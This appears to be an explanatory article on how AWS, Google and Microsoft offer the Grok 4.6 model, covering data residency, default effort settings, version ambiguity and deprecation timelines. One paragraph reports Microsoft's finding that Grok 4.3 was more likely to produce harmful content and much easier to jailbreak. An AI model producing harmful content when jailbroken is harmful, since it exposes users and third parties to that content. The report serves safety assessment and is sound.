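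Some companies choose a cloud because the law or a contract restricts where their data can go. AWS can keep Grok 4.6 requests within the United States, and it added the model to its government cloud on 28 August. European customers can call the model on AWS from Frankfurt or Paris, but only with global routing, so AWS may process the request on another continent. Google lists only US and global processing, and the only option in Microsoft's price table was global. A company that must keep its data in the European Union therefore couldn't use any of the three as listed.

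### Why a listing says little about quality

When a cloud company adds a model, it has decided that customers want the model and that it can run it, but it hasn't necessarily found that the model is good. Microsoft's announcement praises Grok 4.6's results on Terminal-Bench 3.0, 3DCodeBench and AA-Briefcase, but a note under each chart attributes the scores to the model's provider, so they add nothing to SpaceXAI's own evidence.

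Microsoft reports in *grok-4.3* that its tests found Grok 4.3 less safe than the other models it sells directly. The model was more likely to produce harmful content and much easier to jailbreak. Microsoft requires customers to use its content filter and a safety message with Grok 4.3, and warns that these probably won't remove all the risks. Its August page for Grok 4.6 gives no comparable assessment, so it doesn't show whether the newer model would do better.

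Grok 4.6 can also perform differently across platforms because their default settings differ. It runs at low effort by default on Bedrock and at high effort in Cursor. High effort scored nine points more than low effort on the August version of the Intelligence Index, so a developer who switches from Cursor to Bedrock without changing the setting could easily conclude that Amazon is serving a worse version.

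The versions themselves could also differ, because SpaceXAI updated Grok 4.6 after its release and the clouds use the name "grok-4.6" without identifying which version they run. A company that cares about LatchBio's biosecurity result for the updated version should run its own safety tests on the cloud it plans to use.

### How long access may last

Google added Grok 4.7 as a preview on 30 September but still listed Grok 4.6 for general use on 11 October. On 8 July, Google announced that it would shut down the older Grok 4.1 models on 20 August, which gave developers about six weeks to switch. Grok 4.6 customers might get similar notice.

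AWS gave more notice for Grok 4.3, promising to keep it until at least June 2027, a year after its launch on Bedrock. As of 8 September, AWS had set no end date for Grok 4.6. Microsoft tends to be slow to move models out of preview. Moneypenny (2026) reported in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* that Grok 4.0 arrived on Foundry in September 2025 and became generally available only the following February. If Grok 4.6 took as long, it would stay in preview until early 2027.
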